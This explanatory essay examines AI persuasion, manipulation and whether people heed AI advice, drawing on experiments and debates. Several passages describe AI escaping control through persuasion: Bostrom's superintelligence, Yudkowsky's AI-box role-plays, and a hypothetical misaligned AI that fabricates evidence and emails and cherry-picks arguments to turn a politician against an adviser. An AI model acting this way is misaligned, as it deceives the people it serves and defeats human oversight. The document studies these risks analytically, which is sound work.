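# Whether advanced AI could persuade people to act against their interests, and whether people would heed AI advice

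## The two questions and what would count as an answer

The influence of artificial intelligence (AI) over human choices raises two main questions. The first is whether a highly capable AI system could talk people into choices that harm them. The second is whether people would listen to such a system if it gave sound advice on a grave problem, such as a threat to human survival. Both became practical questions with the spread of chatbots, which people now consult about their money, health and politics.

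Two invented cases illustrate the questions. In the first, a retired teacher asks a chatbot what to do with her savings, and over a week it persuades her to put all of them into a property venture, which fails. In the second, a health ministry's disease-tracking AI correctly warns that a lethal virus is about to spread and recommends closing the airports, but the ministers do nothing because of the cost.

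Both stories depend on how much an AI's communication changes what people choose. One could write this effect as the probability that a person makes a certain choice after hearing from the AI, minus the probability that the person would have made it anyway. It was close to one for the teacher, who would have been better off if it had been zero. The effect on the ministers was zero, and many people would have lived if it had been large.

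A remedy that only reduces AI's influence, such as a campaign telling the public never to believe machines, would have protected the teacher but would make the ministers' mistake more common. Both would be better served by influence that rises and falls with the quality of the advice. Answering one question also doesn't settle the other. A population could be easy to swindle and still ignore warnings, because a swindler offers people something they want, while a warning usually asks them to give something up.

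Philosophers have noticed that influence between humans has the same two sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the work of Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite vice, in her account, is withholding helpful advice or letting a drunken guest drive home. Both vices belong to the person in a position to influence others, whereas in the airport case the adviser spoke up and the failure was the listeners'.

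### Kinds of influence

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what a person believes or does, whether through honest argument or dishonest tricks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word this way. Other writers use it only for honest influence. Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives them. Under the broader definition, both are kinds of persuasion.

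The teacher's savings can illustrate the main kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. The chatbot would be doing this if it sent her the venture's audited accounts, its fees and the failure rate of similar schemes, and she could check all of it and say no. If it falsely tells her that the government guarantees the investment, that is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Deception is one form of manipulation, which is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Manipulation can also use only true statements. For example, the chatbot might truthfully remind her every evening that her late husband thought her timid, until she invests to be rid of the guilt.

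Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The chatbot would be coercing the teacher if it threatened to send her medical records to her neighbours unless she transferred the money. She may reason well and still pay, because the threat has made her alternatives worse. Manipulation leaves the alternatives as they were and, in the philosopher Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

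A nudge changes how options are presented. Suppose the teacher's investment app lists the venture first and ticks its box in advance, and she can untick it with one tap. Nobody has argued with her or threatened her, yet more people will end up in the venture than if the box had started empty. Whether nudges manipulate has long been disputed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

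The boundaries of manipulation are no clearer. Some theorists define it as hidden influence, but people who are nagged or guilt-tripped usually know what is happening. Others define it as any non-rational influence, which would include the gruesome photographs on cigarette packets. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation in the space between rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and elsewhere denies that it has a sharp boundary. Rational persuasion and manipulation can also occur in the same conversation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites good research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

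Omission is the hardest case for anyone policing AI systems. A chatbot could tell the teacher forty true and relevant things about the venture and leave out its founder's two bankruptcies. Each statement would count as rational persuasion on its own. But if the omission is deliberate and she can't easily notice it, the conversation as a whole impairs her reasoning, and someone who checks only for false statements will miss the problem.

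### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from the method itself, when someone bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off as a result. On this view, manipulation always involves some process harm, and rational persuasion involves none.

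Either kind of persuasion can end well or badly. An adviser may give excellent reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal when nobody in the conversation knows that the child is allergic to one ingredient. Someone else might manipulate a friend into not going back to an abusive partner. The friend is better off, though most people would still have preferred an honest approach.

The distinction also applies to the airport case. Suppose the AI system had invented death tolls to frighten the ministers into closing the airports. It would have saved lives by manipulating a government. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, so many would accept it in such an emergency. But once the ministers found out, they would have good reason to discount the system's next warning.

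Lawmakers have to decide which harm to forbid. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so a manipulative chatbot that changes nobody's behaviour falls outside the ban. Developers who test a model before release can observe what it writes but not how it will affect future users, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics as well as results.

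### Three standards for a person's interests

Judging whether a choice went against someone's interests requires a view of what those interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* ties self-interest to how well a life goes for the person living it, but philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what makes a life go well. Researchers need a more workable standard, and three are available. The first is material loss, where the person ends up with less money, health or freedom. The second is informed reversal, where the person would have chosen otherwise with full knowledge of the facts. The third is regret, where the person later wishes they could undo the choice.

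Money lost is an imperfect measure of harm. A donor who gives £50 to a famine appeal has suffered a material loss. But if the donor has read the charity's accounts, would give again and is still glad of the gift a year later, they have come to no harm in any ordinary sense. Philosophers have not settled whether doing good is also good for the person who does it, and counting money cannot settle it. If a chatbot had invented the charity's results, the donor would have been harmed, because they would have kept the money had they known the truth.

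Material loss is almost useless as a test of whether a vote went against the voter's interests, because one ballot hardly ever changes the voter's own circumstances. Regret is not much better, because nobody sees how the losing candidate would have governed. Informed reversal does fit, and political scientists have tested it. In mock elections that Richard Lau ran, people voted and then read briefing books on their chosen candidate and one other. The researchers encouraged them to switch if the extra information warranted it. Rutgers University reported that about 70 percent stayed with their choice, so about three in ten votes failed the test with no AI involved. By this standard, a persuasive chatbot harms voters only to the extent that it raises that share, and it could also lower it.

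A loan at a concealed and ruinous interest rate is usually against the borrower's interests by every standard. Even here the standards can conflict, because a borrower who never learns that the bank next door charged half as much won't regret the loan. People can also regret a loan that was sensible when they took it, for example if they lose their job a month later.

A deeper weakness of regret as a test is that people may be content whichever way they are steered. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who introduced the idea of the nudge, want nudges to leave people better off as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her automatically in a cheap health plan and who is content with it. In a parallel world the employer enrols her in an expensive plan, and she is content with that too,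 so her satisfaction can't show which plan the employer should have chosen. Thomas, who is seriously ill, follows his doctor's advice to have an operation, and in a parallel world follows the opposite advice just as readily. Sunstein grants that such cases call for a direct inquiry into welfare, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Sugden (2017), in a reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein shift between two readings of their own criterion. The worry about AI is that a sufficiently skilled persuader would leave its victims grateful, and a test based on regret would then miss the harm.

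Informed reversal is therefore the best of the three for this purpose, though it has problems too. People can get exactly what they want and be worse off for it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* points out, so a sound test has to correct for ignorance. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no such account can work, while Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks that some versions survive the usual objections. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* raises a more practical problem from behavioural economics, which is that people often construct their preferences at the moment of choosing, so there may be no settled informed choice to compare against. Sunstein suggests a way round this, which is to look at what informed, active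 choosers typically select. Researchers could give one group the full facts and no persuader, then measure how far the choices of people who met the AI differ from that group's.

A changed mind is not enough to show harm by any of these standards. A friend who talks the teacher out of the venture also changes her mind. Simon notes that the skill that might help people quit smoking or drop a conspiracy theory could also serve a cult or a fraud. Counting the minds an AI has changed measures how strong its influence is, but not whether it harmed anyone.

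### Measuring influence

Strength is the part researchers can measure well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used the now-standard design. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the stance again.

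The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude, in points on that scale, between the people who met the persuader and the control group. If the first group averages 61 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 11 points. People who seek out a political argument differ from people who avoid one, and random assignment spreads such differences evenly across large groups. The neutral chat accounts for any change in answers caused by talking to a chatbot or answering the same question twice.

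Simon puts the average effect in what is probably the largest public experiment at around 10 points, roughly the difference between mild opposition and indifference. That average could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move at all, and the difference would matter a good deal to an election campaign.

The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the control group read cards that favoured one side, so the result shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their persuaders with no persuasion at all. The same chatbot would tend to look weaker in the DeepMind design, so figures from the two are not directly comparable. The size of the effect also depends on when attitudes are measured, because a change seen a minute after the conversation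 may have mostly faded some months later.

Signing a public petition or donating money takes at least a little more commitment than moving a slider to report an opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) measured both kinds of response among 14,779 UK adults. After talking to a chatbot, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The chatbots raised both support for the petitions and the number of signatures, but the sizes of the two effects were almost uncorrelated across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type (r = 0.05). In a second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight at producing signatures.

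With only fifteen points and eight points, a moderate link could go unnoticed. Still, the researchers have a plausible explanation for the gap. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed but had not yet acted. Evidence on whether an AI could get the teacher to transfer her savings should therefore come from studies of money transfers. Even those studies will not show ruinous losses, because research ethics forbids doing participants serious harm. Experimenters work with small sums and petitions instead, and treat a change in belief or behaviour as a stand-in for that harm.

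### Trusting, following and being right to follow

The question about sound advice requires distinguishing trust in AI from following its advice, since people often say "trust" when they mean something else. Trust is an attitude, which El-Sayed and colleagues take to be a willingness to depend on another party despite the possibility of bad consequences. Following advice is a behaviour, and a common measure of it is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's after hearing the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

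Suppose an AI system recommends closing the airports. A minister who distrusts the system may close them anyway because the country's own virologists agree with it, while a minister who trusts it completely may lack the votes in cabinet. A survey of trust would lead us to predict both decisions wrongly. Because decisions also depend on such factors, agreement between an AI's recommendation and a government's decision shows little about influence unless we know what the government would have done without the recommendation.

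Whether someone was right to follow advice is also a separate question, and it depends on what that person could know at the time. Suppose the system gives a 5 percent chance of an epidemic that would cost the country $1 trillion, and that closing the airports would certainly prevent it at a cost of $20 billion. The expected loss from doing nothing is 5 percent of $1 trillion, or $50 billion, so ministers with no better estimate ought to close the airports. There is still a 95 percent chance that no epidemic would have come anyway, in which case closing the airports would look like panic and leaving them open would look wise, even though the advice to close them was good.

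Trusting an adviser does little to help people tell good advice from bad. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, the share of claims found to be inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A person in that position has to rely on the adviser's past record or on someone who can check the claims independently.

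## How far could AI persuasion go? The case for near-irresistible influence and the case for firm limits

The retired teacher's story matters more if such stories could become common. Some writers expect AI to grow more persuasive as it grows more intelligent, until hardly anyone can resist it. Others expect its influence to meet firm limits, because people judge what they hear and have always lived among others who want something from them. The most powerful systems in dispute don't exist yet, so no experiment can settle the question, and both sides argue from history, biology and the behaviour of weaker systems.

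### From intelligence to influence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic case that advanced AI could become very powerful. He argues that humans became the dominant species because our brains have an only slightly wider set of abilities than those of other animals, so a mind far above the human level would probably become far more powerful than we are. Such a mind could also acquire any skill it lacked at the start. Even a system that was good only at programming could build itself the missing abilities, including empathy and political judgment, so Bostrom warns against picturing a superintelligence as a brilliant nerd who is hopeless with people.

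Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would excel at six kinds of task, one of which is social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, the system could use this ability to escape human control, gather support and get people to act as it wishes. To count as what Bostrom calls a "superpower", the ability must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The system would therefore have to be more persuasive than all governments, churches and advertising agencies combined, including any AI they had, and not just the best human persuader.

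The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the first premise in a review that the guide quotes. He points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. One member of the reading group traced human power to culture instead, since people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing and little technology. This objection weakens Bostrom's case less than it seems to, because an AI trained on the written record would begin with much of that culture. A bigger gap in the argument is that power over nature differs from power over people, who can question the motives of anyone trying to influence them.

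### Talking one's way out of a box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tried to demonstrate the danger of AI persuasion by playing the AI himself. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless on sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with its makers. His standard reply, repeated in *Shut up and do the impossible*, is that humans "are not secure systems" and a superintelligence would simply persuade them to release it.

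In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this in two role-plays, the first AI-box experiments. He played a confined AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the AI was still in its box at the end, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out.

Yudkowsky then wrote down a full set of rules. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say it has provided one, and the game continues as if the cure existed. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

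He later played three more games and lost two, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, so he won three of five overall. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit and also persuaded many of his gatekeepers, but not all.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. But his policy was to play only against people who recommended such boxes and couldn't imagine being persuaded. The gatekeepers also risked only money, whereas a real gatekeeper's decision might endanger the world.

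Secrecy is the most serious problem with this evidence. Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret so that sceptics couldn't read it and claim it would never have worked on them, but this also prevents anyone from checking whether it would work outside a game. For instance, a gatekeeper might have given in because a surprising result would make the public take the danger of AI more seriously, a reason no guard of a real AI would have.

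The games count against the idea that a person who firmly resolves to say no will always say no. They don't show that text can overcome everyone, since Yudkowsky lost twice. The rules also make the gatekeeper decide without talking to friends or colleagues, whereas any sensible laboratory would involve more than one person in the decision.

### Altman's forecast

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much wider public. In a social media post on 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he wrote that he expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence. He thought this might lead to some very strange outcomes but gave no argument for the prediction.

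A contributor to *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued for the opposite order, with AI overtaking humans in mathematics long before it overtakes them in persuasion. The contributor reasoned that natural selection must have honed persuasive ability, which has long helped people to reproduce, but did not hone mathematical ability in the same way. The contributor was not sure of this, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

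*Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) summarises trials in which AI has since out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations, which lends Altman some support. But superhuman persuasion in the full sense means being clearly better than the best humans across settings, and typed chat in an online study is only one setting.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman described a subtler worry, that a model might take over the world by accident. Much of humanity would talk to it, and as it kept learning from the world, it would slowly convince everyone of something without anyone intending that. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

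Altman and Cowen could both be right. Altman estimated that 10 percent of the world, or roughly 800 million people, would use ChatGPT that week. If ChatGPT persuaded 1 percent of them to adopt a view they would not otherwise have held, the other 99 percent would have the same experience as Cowen, but eight million people would still have changed their minds in the same direction.

### An adviser it usually pays to believe

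An AI that intended to deceive people might not need much eloquence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes a hypothetical system that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers never wanted. In its scenario, a busy politician relies on the system for almost everything. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

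The AI tells the politician that a trusted human adviser is secretly undermining them. A think-tank report faults the adviser's record, and angry emails from constituents contradict the adviser's recommendations. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available.

The author grants that such a system could not convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but it wouldn't have to. A lie about an adviser's loyalty is plausible, and it would come among many surprising reports that were true. Suppose the AI makes 200 surprising claims in a year and one of them is a lie. A politician who believes them all will be right 99.5 percent of the time, which few human sources could match. Checking ten claims at random would give the politician a 5 percent chance of picking the lie. The politician would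 have to check 180 for a 90 percent chance, while rivals who trusted their own AI would get more done.

A sensible politician would check the claims with the highest stakes instead of a random sample. Perhaps only five of the 200 claims would lead to a dismissal or something equally serious, and the politician could find time to check five. This works only if the politician can check them against evidence the AI has not shaped. The author doubts there would be much, because the AI would summarise the documents and decide which messages deserved attention. It could also mislead by emphasis, without saying anything false. A second AI might expose the deception, but only if it had access to the evidence and was not colluding with the first.

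Officials have already acted on plausible falsehoods from a machine. One of the essay's readers cites British police who banned an Israeli football club's fans from a match, partly because an AI had invented an earlier visit by the club. There was no sign of any plan to deceive the police.

Another reader objected that democracies have survived technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own fields and have political biases. The author replied that human advisers have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advised still did most of the important thinking themselves. The reader agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI, but thought it odd to call that persuasion when the danger came from the system's competence.

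The reader's correction is fair. The politician's AI exploits trust it earned over a long period, and the scenario assumes that this AI is hostile, that other AI systems collude with it and that nobody has taken precautions. A chatbot the retired teacher had been talking to for a week would have far less trust to exploit.

### Honest persuasion as a lower bound

An AI might not need to lie to be very persuasive. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, and that this is easiest when it is true. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, and it could prove the benefit with true evidence. Deception could only add to this ability, so honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI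 could be. Binder expects this lower bound to be well above the human level for sufficiently intelligent systems.

His model is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The leader had almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson found out what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because he could get them what they wanted.

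A broker can gain influence without lying. Suppose a senator from a farming state has a seat on the banking committee, which is worth 3 points to her, and would value a seat on the agriculture committee at 8. A senator from a big city has the agriculture seat, which is worth 2 points to him, and would value the banking seat at 9. If they swap, she gains 5 points and he gains 7. The broker who arranges the swap can ask each of them for a favour that reduces their gain by 2 points, and both will still be better off, by 3 and 5.

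The hard part is finding the swap. Among 203 seats there are 20,503 possible pairs, and among a million people there are about 500 billion. No human could search through so many, but an AI that knew what everyone wanted might be able to.

The supply of good deals limits how high the lower bound can be. Honest evidence could not have persuaded the teacher to take on a venture that was bound to fail, unless the AI had paid her more than she stood to lose. When an AI does pay, its influence comes partly from the money. A rich employer can get strangers to run errands without being persuasive, so part of what Binder calls persuasion is ordinary trade.

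Even so, a series of deals can leave people worse off although each one is good for the person who accepts it. Binder worries mainly that such deals would concentrate power. Suppose an AI offers each of a town's 1,000 residents a deal worth $100, and each deal also gives the AI a little more power over the town, which costs every resident 20 cents. Accepting leaves a resident $99.80 better off than refusing, whatever the neighbours do. But if all 1,000 accept, each gains $100 and loses $200. A resident who alone refused would lose $199.80 and gain nothing. More generally, if n people each gain g from their own deal and every deal costs everyone h, each person does better by accepting, but they all end up worse off if everyone accepts, whenever g is larger than h but smaller than n × h.

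Someone can also lose through a series of her own deals if her alternatives get worse between them. Suppose a shopkeeper pays an accountant $1,000 a month. An AI offers the same service for $700, and she and the accountant's other clients switch to it, so he retires. The AI then raises its price to $1,400, and she accepts again because the nearest remaining accountant charges $1,500. Each decision saved her money compared with the alternative at the time, but she now pays $400 a month more than she did at the start. If the AI foresaw this and didn't tell her, it misled her by omission. But she might have accepted the first offer even if she had known, since her fees alone would not have kept the accountant in business.

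Competition between AI systems could limit the damage, because a rival could undercut the $1,400. Binder also considers a "guardian-angel" AI that would compare offers on a person's behalf. He is not confident that competition would stay even, because the system that finds the best trades can use its profits to find more.

### Vigilant listeners

The case for firm limits starts with an evolutionary argument in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), a paper by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier and several colleagues. If our ancestors had believed everything they heard, liars would have exploited them until listening did them more harm than good, and communication would have broken down. People still listen to one another, so they must be able to filter out enough lies to make listening worthwhile. On this account, they check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the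 speaker is competent and whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them.

In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier goes further and argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including much propaganda and advertising, and that the successful ones mostly tell people what they were already inclined to believe. He also rejects the common idea that people will believe anything when they are tired or distracted. In his view, people who can't use their more sophisticated checks fall back on what they thought before, which makes them harder to persuade. If he is right, manipulators who bypass people's reasoning will often fail to change their minds.

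The filters clearly let some lies through, since fraudsters still make a living. They also evolved to deal with human speakers. A customer can guess that a salesman is on commission, but even an AI's makers may not know its goals. The politician's AI would pass every check, because its claim is plausible, its record is excellent and its motive is hidden. Binder's broker would pass even more easily, because it tells people the truth. The senators traded with Johnson even though they were vigilant about his motives.

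A defender of Mercier and Sperber could answer that vigilance is working properly in such cases. Careful listeners ought to believe an adviser with an excellent record and accept deals that benefit them. An AI could become very influential by being useful, but would lose that influence once people caught it deceiving them. The weakness in this answer is that people may catch the deception too late. The teacher's venture would eventually fail and expose the chatbot, but by then her savings would be gone.

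### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, questions whether superior intelligence brings control. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, he asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could get his cat into a cat carrier. Even if Hawking had spent his career studying cat behaviour, he couldn't have persuaded an unwilling cat to go in. Albert Einstein could have used his hands, but his intellect would not have helped and he might still have failed. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers whose machine-gun campaign against emus in the 1930s failed because the birds scattered. He argues that an AI on a server would be in Hawking's position, and that it might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

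In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Matthew Gray argues that it is easier to persuade, hire or blackmail a person through text than to persuade a cat, because people cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone over the internet to put it there. Gray also thinks that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as they did when humans went from hunting rats with clubs to using poison and birth control.

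Gray has the stronger argument here. The cat is a poor comparison for a person because nobody can explain anything to it or offer it a job. Language models have also learned from human writing to talk much as people do, which weakens the doubt about an AI thinking like a human. But Gray shows only that an AI could reach people through text. That falls far short of controlling them, since people can understand a request and still refuse it, as teenagers often do with their parents.

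Cegłowski has a better defence elsewhere in the talk. He says he is incredibly persuadable and used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to late-night radio until he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He now considers who is making an argument as well as the argument itself. If visitors in funny robes made an ironclad case that a spacecraft was coming, he would take them for a cult. Someone who follows this rule can refuse to act on an argument even when they can't rebut it.

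The rule works well against bizarre requests, such as a plea to release a confined AI. It would not protect the politician, because the lie about the adviser doesn't look strange. It would also lead people to reject a true warning about something unprecedented, the failure that led to deaths in the airport case.

### What campaigns achieve

Sceptics can point to political campaigns, which employ professional persuaders and spend enormous sums but seem to get little for it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined the results of 49 field experiments. Most of these compared randomly chosen voters whom a campaign had contacted by post, by phone or at the door with others it had left alone. The best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Some campaigns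 changed minds by contacting voters long before election day, but those effects faded.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, which makes it less likely that a message tailored to one kind of voter would have a large effect.

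But it is unusually hard to persuade people in general elections, because most voters can learn what they want to know from party labels, and each side's messages compete with the other's. Kalla and Broockman found more sign of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels are less of a guide. The teacher had no similar guide to property ventures, and nobody was arguing the other side.

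Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. Olejnik's *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* describes experiments in which a brief conversation with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences more than professional campaign videos do. He attributes this to the volume of factual-sounding claims, not to any understanding of psychology. Sceptics can reply that people in such experiments have agreed to take part, while a real campaign must first get voters' attention.

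### Learning to persuade

The remaining argument for limits is that an AI would have trouble getting the feedback it needs to become a master persuader. Computers became superhuman at chess partly because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. A persuader who wants to change how someone will vote next year has to wait a year for the result. Even then, nobody can observe how that person would have voted without the persuasion.

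Learning is even slower when effects are small. Suppose half of all people would make a certain choice anyway, and a new wording raises that share to 51 percent. An experimenter would need about 40,000 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Testing one change of wording would therefore mean following 80,000 people, perhaps for months.

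A company with 800 million weekly users has enough people for 10,000 such experiments at once. But it mostly sees what they do on its own service, such as whether they come back the next day, and rarely learns how they voted or what they came to regret. A system trained on this data might become very good at pleasing people and keeping their attention without becoming good at changing their decisions in the long run.

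Scarce feedback protects votes and settled beliefs more than savings, because Binder's broker gets an immediate yes or no to each offer and a fraudster soon sees whether the money has arrived. It would protect all of these less if an AI could work out how people respond from the written record of human life, as Bostrom's superintelligence presumably could.

### The facts in dispute

Whether AI can beat the best human persuaders is the easiest of the disputed facts to test. If natural selection has already brought gifted humans close to the limit of verbal persuasion, AI should match them and then improve little. If AI clearly surpasses them, the limit must be higher, and sceptics will be left with only the argument that listeners resist persuasion.

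The two sides also disagree about whether truth protects listeners. If people are as vigilant as Mercier believes, false claims should reduce a persuader's influence, at least among listeners who can notice them. If people can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI could gain influence by making things up. And if Binder is right, an AI that told only the truth could still gain a dangerous amount of power.

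The two sides also disagree about whether effects measured in the laboratory would last outside it. Sceptics expect them to shrink once people are busy, hear opposing arguments and have months to forget, as the effects of early campaigning did. Those who fear great influence expect them to grow with an assistant that people consult every day, because it already has their attention and has years to earn their trust.

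## Would AI advice be ignored or obeyed? Two opposite forecasts

People who are wary of dishonest AIs would be just as wary of an AI giving an accurate warning. Some writers expect people to ignore such a warning, as the ministers ignored the advice to close the airports. Others expect people to follow AI advice so readily that they gradually stop deciding anything important for themselves.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

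Writers who expect people to ignore good advice usually point to climate change. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Noah Gordon replied in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). Gordon accepts that AI might bring great technical advances, perhaps including the "perfect battery" that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered about, but argues that new technology may not change political relations fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Recent climate models, for instance, assume that carbon removal from the air will grow a thousandfold in two or three decades, although nobody makes money from it.

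The climate scientist Peter Gleick made the point more bluntly on social media, where he blamed politicians in the pocket of fossil-fuel interests, not a lack of information. Someone replied with a joke in which a person asks an AI to solve the world's climate and political problems. The AI recommends cleaning up the power grid and taxing billionaires, and the person objects that this is not what they had in mind. An article in Time draws a similar lesson from a report by the UN's climate science panel. It attributes inaction mainly to weak political will, investors who won't give up fossil fuels and the power of entrenched interests, and hardly at all to a lack of technology. *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems* (Johnstone, 2026) extends the argument well beyond climate and rejects the idea that a smarter machine could end cruelty and abuse.

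Political will and knowledge are harder to separate than these writers suggest, because knowledge can make a remedy cheaper, and a cheaper remedy takes less will. If replacing a country's coal plants would cost every household $900 a year, few governments would dare to do it. If a better battery cut the cost to $50, an ordinary government might do it with no more will than it has now.

Climate change may also be an unrepresentative example. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, calls climate change a failure of will but the danger from AI a failure of knowledge, since nobody yet knows how to prevent it. An adviser who found a missing remedy would contribute something that pressure on politicians could not. The climate comparison therefore works best for problems like the airport case, where the remedy is known and expensive.

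### Who pays for the doubt

People who would have to pay to fix a problem have a reason to dispute that it exists. Suppose a ban on a chemical would cost its three makers $1 billion each and save 100 million people $60 each, so that its benefits would be twice its costs. Each maker could sensibly spend up to $100 million on a campaign that lowered the chance of a ban by ten percentage points. A citizen with $60 at stake won't spend an evening reading about toxicology, so most of the money in the debate would come from the makers, who gain from doubt.

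The citizen would struggle to judge the dispute anyway. An honest toxicologist and a hired one can both cite studies and speak confidently about doses, and a language model can now do the same on anyone's behalf. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having been lied to was barely related to the accuracy of what they heard.

An adviser's record of past answers is a better guide to its accuracy than its fluency, but a record takes time to build. Someone would need about 60 answers from each of two advisers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Collecting 60 answers takes two months if an adviser forecasts the weather daily, but could take more than a thousand years if it forecasts pandemics.

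### An AI for each side

The chemical's makers could also use an AI of their own. Legislators who want to wait need only a respectable disagreement, so the AI wouldn't have to convince anyone that the chemical was safe. The makers might not have to build a biased system either. If ten existing systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of giving a reassuring answer, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would do so, and the makers could publish that answer and withhold the rest. Systems with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, which would lower the figure, but the makers could also reword the question until they got an answer they liked.

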